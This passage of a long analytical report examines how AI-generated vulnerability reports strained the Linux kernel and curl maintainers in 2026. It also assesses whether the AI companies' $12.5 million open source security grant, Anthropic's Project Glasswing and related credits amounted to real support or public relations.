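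Accurate reports also brought duplicates. Tarreau said that every day the team now saw two people report the same bug, which had never happened before. A private list makes this worse because nobody outside the team can see that someone has already reported a flaw. By May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, was describing the list as "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot reported that maintainers spent their time forwarding messages or telling senders that a fix had gone in weeks earlier. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often found the same bug on the same day.

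Torvalds concluded that a bug found with AI is "pretty much by definition not secret", since anyone with the same tool can find it. The project told people to report such bugs publicly to the maintainers of the affected code, in concise plain text and with a verified way to reproduce the fault (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). Public reporting reduces duplicates, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before a fix exists. In late June, the abstract of a keynote by Kroah-Hartman (2026) still described the kernel as "inundated" with AI-created reports and said that maintainers were using AI themselves to manage the work.

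### Curl, April to November

Curl had begun receiving good AI reports while the number of false ones was still increasing. The first came from Google's Big Sleep team on 11 August 2025. That autumn, two researchers using other AI tools sent the project more than 400 suspected problems, and few of those the curl team had checked were completely wrong. The winter's false reports came from similar technology, but the people who sent the accurate ones used it competently.

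After curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, good reports became normal. In late April Stenberg said that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before 2025, and that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. He asked other developers online whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects said they did, including Firefox, Python, Git and Wireshark. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had not seen the trend were less likely to answer. Still, it shows that ending the bounty was not the only reason curl's reports improved, since that would not have affected 27 other projects.

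The number of reports remained high for the rest of the year. In one week of April, curl received seven and confirmed one, according to *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. His wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. According to *Daniel's week* of 12 June, the project had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

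The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Its members reviewed new features, improved the documentation and took holidays, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Several other projects copied it. Stenberg also belongs to security teams that did not take a break, and the flow of reports to them hardly slowed. The work resumed when curl began accepting reports again, and the 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

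By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, a number its bug bounty had taken more than six years to reach. Almost all the new ones were minor. On 26 October the project began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker, partly so that more people could help. Stenberg wrote that the key maintainers were overloaded and that the project had to act "to survive".

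He also wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. That is true of reports with invented functions and fake crashes, but many reports still described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. He put the average share that described an ordinary bug at about 43%. Another 15% to 16% were vulnerabilities, so about two in five reports were neither, although the average may include some of the winter's slop. If reports arrived at double the 2025 rate, that would be about 150 a year, close to the 172 that failed to identify a vulnerability in 2025. Some were duplicates, and others complained about unclear documentation.

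Google's open source bounty also continued to receive false reports, so the company suspended it in October. This is consistent with curl's experience if rewards were still attracting people who did not check their findings.

### What the funders' own tools sent

During the winter, nobody could say whose models had produced the false reports. By mid-2026, two of the funders were openly connected with reviews of curl's code. One review used Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic shared through Project Glasswing. In another, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. In late October, curl also joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that repeatedly scans open source projects.

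| Review of curl in 2026 | Issues reported as security problems | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22, of varying severity | 1 by 12 June |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The scanner's 45 findings arrived in a single email on 5 November. The team judged 36 of them to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. One finding was the opposite of the truth, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He added that the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The reports were also far too long. Many came with a proposed patch, but the team usually had to write the fix itself. Eleven of the bugs still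 had no fix when Stenberg published his account.

OSS Scanner had also helped find a flaw in curl that was only the third since 2021 the project had rated high severity. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in rare conditions, could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, cut two weeks from its release schedule and released a fix 29 days after the report. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely.

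Anthropic publishes its totals for all projects. The May figures are from Openwall (2026), except the number of unreviewed findings, which is from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The November figures are from the company's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
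| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more findings and learned of 532 more patches, so the number of findings without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic warns that the unreviewed findings may include false positives, and it misses some patches that projects release without an advisory. But the gap is so large that missed patches probably don't explain most of it. In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only cover the 75 out of 530 that had been patched.

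Outside security firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid by November, while curl's own team accepted only 11% of the scanner's findings as vulnerabilities. The firms reviewed different findings, mostly ones that looked serious, and counted a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it. Curl's breakdown is more useful for estimating maintainers' workload because it separates vulnerabilities that need an advisory from bugs that need only a fix.

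Anthropic conceded in May that verifying and patching had become the bottleneck, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It had also confirmed many flaws that it did not yet have the capacity to report. Reporting them faster would add to the maintainers' backlog, but waiting would leave users exposed.

### Pull requests in the October survey

On 20 October the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time in Half* gave figures that seem to contradict Stenberg's claim that the slop was gone. Maintainers estimated that AI slop made up 25% of incoming pull requests, and 31% in large projects. Contributions had grown since generative AI arrived for 59% of maintainers and 69% of those on large projects.

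The survey does not contradict him, because it measured pull requests rather than security reports, and a project could receive good vulnerability reports and bad code. The 25% is an estimate, not a count of rejected pull requests, so it depends on what each maintainer considers slop. The release's summary omits how many people the foundation surveyed and how it chose them, so it is hard to tell how far the percentages apply to open source in general. Red Hat, a software company, sponsored the study, and OpenSSF supported it.

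The survey also found that AI made contributors and maintainers up to 50% more productive. Some maintainers may therefore have saved time on their own code because of AI but lost time on other people's. The 25% figure gives the funders' critics good evidence that low-quality AI contributions were still common in October, but it doesn't show that false vulnerability reports were.

### Blame and benefit when the reports are accurate

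In March, Rudra had complained about reports that people generated without research, but most of the reports that curl and the kernel were now receiving did not fit that description. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that he does not call these reports "slop" because the word implies that they are wrong. People had urged him to ignore anything made with AI. He replied that a real vulnerability is just as dangerous to users if AI found it.

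The critics' claim about responsibility became easier to prove, at least against Anthropic. In the winter, the critics had based it on the funders' market share. By November, Anthropic was publishing a count of the findings it had sent. It could decide how many to send and how thoroughly to check them first, whereas it had no such control over strangers who pasted code into a chatbot.

Even so, the funders' reviews made up only a small part of curl's workload. The three reviews in the table and the September flaw accounted for eight confirmed vulnerabilities, about a tenth of the year's total. Aisle, a security company outside the funding group, had found 35 over roughly a year, more than any other group or individual. Its tools may or may not run on a funder's model, and most people who report flaws to curl do not name the AI they used. The case against the seven funders as a group therefore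 still rests partly on inference.

Accurate reports are a burden, but they can also help projects fix flaws before attackers find them. The September report let curl close a hole before anyone was known to have used it. The duplicates on the kernel's list make this benefit more important, because if two honest researchers can find the same flaw on the same day, an attacker with the same tools can find it too. Stenberg made a similar point about the scanner's 45 findings, saying that somebody else would probably have found them if curl had not asked Anthropic for them.

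The benefit is much smaller for most of the flaws reported to curl. Stenberg described AI tools trying combinations of options that no real program would use, then reporting whatever went wrong. He wrote that "we save no users" by treating such cases as vulnerabilities. The project cannot simply dismiss them, because if it refuses a CVE number for a genuine flaw, the sender can appeal and another body will issue one. These reports are accurate, but like the AI slop before them, they take up maintainers' time for almost no gain in security.

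Accurate reports also weaken the comparison of the funders to polluters. When a reported flaw is real, fixing it takes the maintainer more work than finding it took the AI company, but everyone who uses the software benefits. Those users include Microsoft, which has shipped curl with Windows for years.

By then curl needed more people rather than better filters. In May Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, although he did not expect much to change. None of them signed up for a support contract during the July pause.

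## What the money did, and whether the grant was public relations

While curl was looking for more developers, several other open source communities took on developers with money from Alpha-Omega, and the March grant paid for at least one of them. This is relevant to the charge that the grant was public relations, because a grant made mainly for show should leave different evidence from one made mainly for security.

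| Test | Would support the charge | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Little money leaves the foundation | Money reaches people who do security work |
| Publication | A large total, few details | Named recipients, amounts and checkable results |
| Control | Funders or managers decide how projects use the help | Maintainers decide |
| Products | Recipients depend on the funders' own AI tools | Recipients can use any tool, or none |
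| Duration | Support ends soon after the press coverage | Support continues |

No single test is conclusive. A company that wanted only publicity might still pay promptly, because a broken promise makes bad publicity.

### Who received grants after March

The clearest example of how the money was used is the Rust programming language. According to the Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*, part of the $12.5 million pays for a full-time security engineer for six months. The foundation chose Jacob Finkelman, who has worked on Rust's package manager since 2018. He reviews Rust and its most used libraries for flaws, and filters out false positives before anything reaches a maintainer.

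The source of the money for the other grants has to be inferred. The PHP Foundation (2026), which supports the language that runs much of the web, announced an Alpha-Omega grant in May for a similar six-month post. It opened its announcement by describing the March grant, but didn't say outright that the March money paid for the new one. The PHP Foundation said that the Drupal Association, which supports a system for building websites in PHP, had received a similar grant. The Rust Foundation described both grants as parallel to its own, so the March money very probably paid for all three.

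The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open source projects, used an Alpha-Omega grant to hire two people and wrote that FreeBSD and Node.js had received similar grants.

| Recipient | What the grant pays for | Link to the March money |
|---|---|---|
| Rust Foundation | One full-time engineer for six months | Stated |
| PHP Foundation | One full-time engineer for six months, plus other team costs | Very probable |
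| Drupal Association | Part of the time of a small team for six months | Very probable |
| Eclipse Foundation | Two security staff | Probable |
| FreeBSD and Node.js | Similar work | Probable |

None of these organisations gave an amount when announcing its grant. Alpha-Omega's earlier grants averaged a little under $300,000. If these six are about the same size, they add up to roughly $1.8 million, or 14% of the $12.5 million. The true total could be well above or below that, but six grants of this kind are unlikely to account for most of the money.

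Alpha-Omega has since paid for other work. In September and October it reported funding a second engineer for Rust and audits of the package registry Hex, the encryption library Mbed TLS, and vLLM, which runs large language models. It was already funding audits and engineers before March, so the money for these may not have come from the grant.

OpenSSF's part is harder to trace. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) lists a guide to writing secure Python, an e-book on AI and open source security, and eight summer mentees, without linking any of them to the grant. OpenSSF also gave its projects free use of Kusari Inspector, a tool that checks proposed code changes, but it got the tool through a partnership with its maker, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026).

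Within a few months, some of the money reached people who do security work, which counts against the strong form of the charge. But neither manager appears to have published how much it has spent, so the available evidence can't disprove a critic's suspicion that most of the $12.5 million is still unspent.

### What the recipients have reported

PHP has some of the most detailed results. In the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), Volker Dusch, who holds the post, wrote that the team had scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and nearly all the big frameworks. It had talked to 35 maintainers and reported hundreds of possible flaws, and maintainers had published nearly a hundred fixes. When about 200 code repositories applied the same fix from a shared template, Dusch counted it once to avoid inflating the total.

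The Drupal Association, by contrast, used its grant to pay for part of several people's time, as Farriss explained in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*. Drupal's rules don't allow engineers to approve their own fixes, so one full-time engineer would have produced fixes faster than volunteers could review them. One person finds and fixes flaws, two members of the existing volunteer security team review the fixes, and a fourth person maintains the servers that distribute Drupal's code. The two reviewers now get some pay for work they used to do for free, which is close to what many maintainers had been asking for.

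Within six weeks the Drupal team had resolved ten security issues, when the promised minimum for the whole six months was eight. That shows progress, but also that the promise was modest. At the end of October Alpha-Omega reported 256 Drupal security advisories in five months, about 50 a month. The volunteer security team kept working throughout, so not all of the advisories can be attributed to the grant.

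A grant made purely for show would not need results as good as these, and outsiders can check the fixes and advisories. But the results do not show whether projects now fix serious flaws faster, which is the standard Alpha-Omega set for itself in March. They are also far short of its target of 10,000 projects. PHP's 300 packages would be 3% of that target, if Alpha-Omega counts a scanned package as a project that uses AI security tools.

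Alpha-Omega requires its grant recipients to report more than it has published about itself. Under its seasonal grant programme, each funded project must publish monthly updates and a blog post at the start, middle and end of its grant. The two managers of the $12.5 million could answer much of the criticism with little effort by publishing similar reports that list the amount of each grant and how much money remains.

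### Who decides how to use the help

Dusch's team sends maintainers its findings and a way to reproduce each fault. Every maintainer who had approached him by June offered to check the findings personally, and they decided when and how to disclose them. He reported only one negative exchange. The Eclipse Foundation described its two new staff as support for maintainers, not an "external audit or enforcement function", and it invites projects to take part in reviews.

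Recipients could also adapt their work as they learned what maintainers needed. Dusch had been unsure how many projects would want help with incoming reports. Few asked, because the reports had improved and many maintainers were checking them with their own AI tools. PHP itself was the exception, because people like to try new security tools on it and its reports are harder to assess than those about ordinary PHP libraries. Dusch admitted in June that he had not yet found much time for it. In September Daniel Scherzer joined the team, according to the PHP Foundation's *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026). Maintainers and the team were spending a lot of time on reports about PHP that were useful but did not describe vulnerabilities.

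The Drupal team had assumed that finding and fixing flaws would be the hard part. After six weeks, Farriss wrote that adapting the security process to the volume of reports was the more interesting problem. The team wanted a tool that would check whether a report had enough detail before a person read it. Drupal's core maintainers limited AI to acting once per issue and did not allow bots to comment on every code change.

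This is the kind of filter that curl and Log4j could have used the previous winter, and Alpha-Omega's three objectives had left it out. Its light agreements therefore seem to have helped maintainers here. In October, Alpha-Omega also published advice from the Rust programme on reducing poor reports by documenting a project's intended use, much as Node.js had done with its threat model.

All these accounts come from people whose future funding depends partly on Alpha-Omega's opinion of their progress, so they have a reason to be positive. The accounts are specific, though, and some include failures. On control, the evidence favours the grant, although Alpha-Omega still chooses which communities receive funding.

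### Project Glasswing and the $2.5 million

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so in April it shared the model only with members of Project Glasswing. AWS, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and another in the video software FFmpeg for 16.

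Anthropic gave $4 million in cash alongside up to $100 million in credits. Of the cash, $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j. The foundation said the gift would help pay for its build systems, security processes and other infrastructure. The other $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which manage the March grant.

It is still unclear whether this was new money. The sum matches the share of the March grant that AWS paid, it went to the same two bodies through the same foundation, and Anthropic wrote in April that it had already "donated" the money. These facts would fit a second announcement of Anthropic's March share. Anthropic, however, presented the gift as part of Glasswing. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) did so again and counted the full $4 million as donations made through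 the project. A reader would naturally take that to mean new money, but neither Anthropic nor the Linux Foundation appears to have said that the gift came on top of the March grant.

Anthropic's cash for the foundation's security work comes to about $2.5 million if the two are the same gift, or about $5 million if they are separate, assuming that Anthropic paid a fifth of the March grant. If they are the same, Anthropic got two rounds of publicity for one gift. Either organisation could easily clarify which is the case.

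Preset, which sells data visualisation software, wrote that news of the Apache donation "landed with a thud in open source circles", partly because of its size.

### Credits and dependence on the funders' tools

Usage credits cannot pay for people's time and can be spent only on the giver's product. Yoon argued in *On AI Funding and Open Source Sustainability* that credits tie research to particular platforms and that the research tends to focus on topics relevant to the sponsor's models. A project that builds its security work around one company's model may also find it awkward to switch when the credits run out.

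After that, Glasswing participants would pay Anthropic's published price of $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. For example, a scan that read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. A large company would hardly notice this expense, but an unpaid maintainer repeating the scan with every release probably would.

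Zemlin had written that Glasswing was designed to ensure that maintainers got the tools free. Anthropic directed individual maintainers to Claude for Open Source, a programme it had started in February. According to Willison, the programme offered six free months of Anthropic's $200-a-month subscription to as many as 10,000 people who worked on projects above a certain size, and invited maintainers of smaller but important projects to apply anyway. At list price, the subscriptions are worth $1,200 each and up to $12 million in total, almost as much as the March grant.

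In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help maintainers secure their software. The credits it has announced for Glasswing and this fund total as much as $135 million, though not all of them are for open source. That is more than 20 times its cash gifts, even if the March and April payments were separate.

So far the Alpha-Omega recipients don't seem locked in. Drupal's team credited Anthropic's tools with several findings, but it sorted about 40,000 old emails to the security team using a model running on its own computers, which also kept sensitive reports private. Dusch's team is helping to build Scrutineer, a shared scanning tool that lets people with access to different models scan projects on the team's behalf. Fixes also stay in the code regardless of which model found the flaw.

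The dependence is stronger where companies restrict what their models will do. Dusch wrote that some models refuse to help develop an attack that would prove a flaw is real, and that his team could help maintainers when this happened because it had access to extended "Cyber" capabilities. A maintainer can switch from one commercial model to another, but needs a company's permission to use either without the usual restrictions. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three levels of access, which security teams must apply to join. There are good reasons for such checks, since the same abilities would help an attacker, but they let the funders decide which volunteers get the strongest tools.

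The products test gives a mixed result. The March grant was money, which its recipients have used to pay people and build tools that do not depend on a single supplier. Anthropic's later and much larger offers mostly promote its own models, though they may also be the cheapest way for a project to find its flaws before attackers do.

### The Techrights post of May 2026

Schestowitz's 12 May article consisted mostly of messages from a free software mailing list. In one, Akira Urushibata wrote that a month after Zemlin promised free tools, maintainers were generally unaware of the promise and the foundation had said nothing more. Urushibata took this as a sign that there had been no notable progress.

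He gave no survey or count of maintainers, so this is an impression, and it was soon out of date because the PHP Foundation announced its grant six days later. His more useful point was that Zemlin had addressed open source developers in general, while Glasswing was a small, closed group. Anthropic later moved some way towards meeting that criticism. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* named maintainers of critical open source software among the priorities for a further expansion.

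Urushibata also asked who would decide which projects were critical. He wrote that the foundation's public list of the "Top 30" projects had 46 entries, including a game engine, and overlapped little with the basic packages of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. His question is a fair one for the managers, but he offered no evidence that Glasswing or Alpha-Omega used the list to choose anyone.

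A second writer, Lars, complained that only 2% to 3% of the "technical portion" of the foundation's budget went to Linux. The figures he quoted from its 2025 annual report show $8.4 million for the kernel out of $284.8 million, or 2.95%. But that total also covers events, training and corporate operations, so the 2.95% is a share of all spending, not just technical spending. The largest item is support for other projects, at $181.9 million, or almost 64%.

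A donor who thinks the Linux Foundation mainly pays for Linux is mistaken, but the figure is not evidence of waste, since the foundation hosts more than a thousand other projects. Lars also wrote that the remaining money went on odd things including Glasswing, but these figures can't include Glasswing, because Anthropic only launched it in April 2026.

The kernel's share of spending is also no evidence about the March grant. The money for Rust, PHP and Drupal would count as non-kernel spending, yet Kroah-Hartman had been more worried about smaller projects than about the kernel.

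### Akrites

In June, all five groups behind the grant joined Akrites, a shared response team whose members also include banks, telecoms companies and security firms. The team is meant to deal with the duplicate reports and conflicting patches that result when many organisations scan the same code. It receives reports, merges duplicates, checks which findings are real, prepares a fix with the affected project and then coordinates disclosure. According to the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega is providing an undisclosed amount of seed funding, so some of the March money may have gone to Akrites.

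Francis Perron, the team's director, described the process in August on a mailing list for open source security (Perron, 2026, *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*). He said Akrites would not pass raw findings to projects. By default, it would prepare a patch before telling anyone else about a flaw, and it would try to involve maintainers early. If it works this way, Akrites would take over much of the checking that has overwhelmed volunteers.

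Akrites's most contested role is "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that nobody looks after. One participant on the same mailing list had heard that Akrites would take over any project that did not fix its flaws fast enough. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation replied that this would happen only where there was no active maintainer. Pipping (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, pointed out that this depended on the meaning of "active", and asked how many weeks without a fix, or without any work on the code, would make a maintainer inactive. A volunteer who looks at a project once a month could reasonably worry about this.

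Abandoned packages do need someone to look after them. According to *Can Chainguard Save Open Source Software From Mythos*, Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, estimated that normal disclosure could be made to work for perhaps half of projects at best, and that projects had adopted fixes for only about 6% of Glasswing's findings. Chainguard is a founding member of Akrites and sells maintained versions of open source software, so he has an interest in this argument. Still, the 6% figure is consistent with Anthropic's own record, which shows that few findings had led to patches.

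In the Slashdot post *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites To Coordinate AI-Driven Open Source Security*, BrianFagioli asked whether the project would give large corporations too much influence over open source. He also quoted the founders' open letter, in which they conceded that "collectively, we need to contribute more". By signing it, the companies behind the March grant endorsed a mild version of their critics' complaint.

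Perron wrote in August that the team was still "shaping up", and Akrites does not appear to have since published a count of the flaws it has fixed. It is too early to count the team as a result of the funding, though the expense of setting up a permanent response team suggests that the funders wanted more than publicity.

### After the first six months

The grant does worst on the duration test. The posts at PHP and Rust were for six months, and PHP's would have ended in November without an extension. The Rust Foundation left room to extend its post if there was money, and the PHP Foundation asked Dusch to write a plan for keeping the team going. Such planning is sensible, but the recipients still have to find the next grant. After only six weeks, Farriss wrote that security work needed "a durable, community-owned funding model, not one-time support".

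The fixes the grants produced will last longer than the salaries, as will the tools and written procedures that the recipients promised to leave behind. Alpha-Omega has published a calendar of grant rounds that runs into 2027, so it expects to keep giving. But maintainers will still be receiving reports then, and none of the five groups appears to have promised to repeat its March payment.

The recipients' success is good publicity for the funders. Farriss ended the account of Drupal's first six weeks by thanking Alpha-Omega for the money and for access to Anthropic's tools. Drupal's volunteer security team got paid help, and Anthropic got a favourable mention that it could not have bought with an advertisement. Evidence that the grant did useful work therefore doesn't rule out that the funders also wanted the credit, or vice versa.
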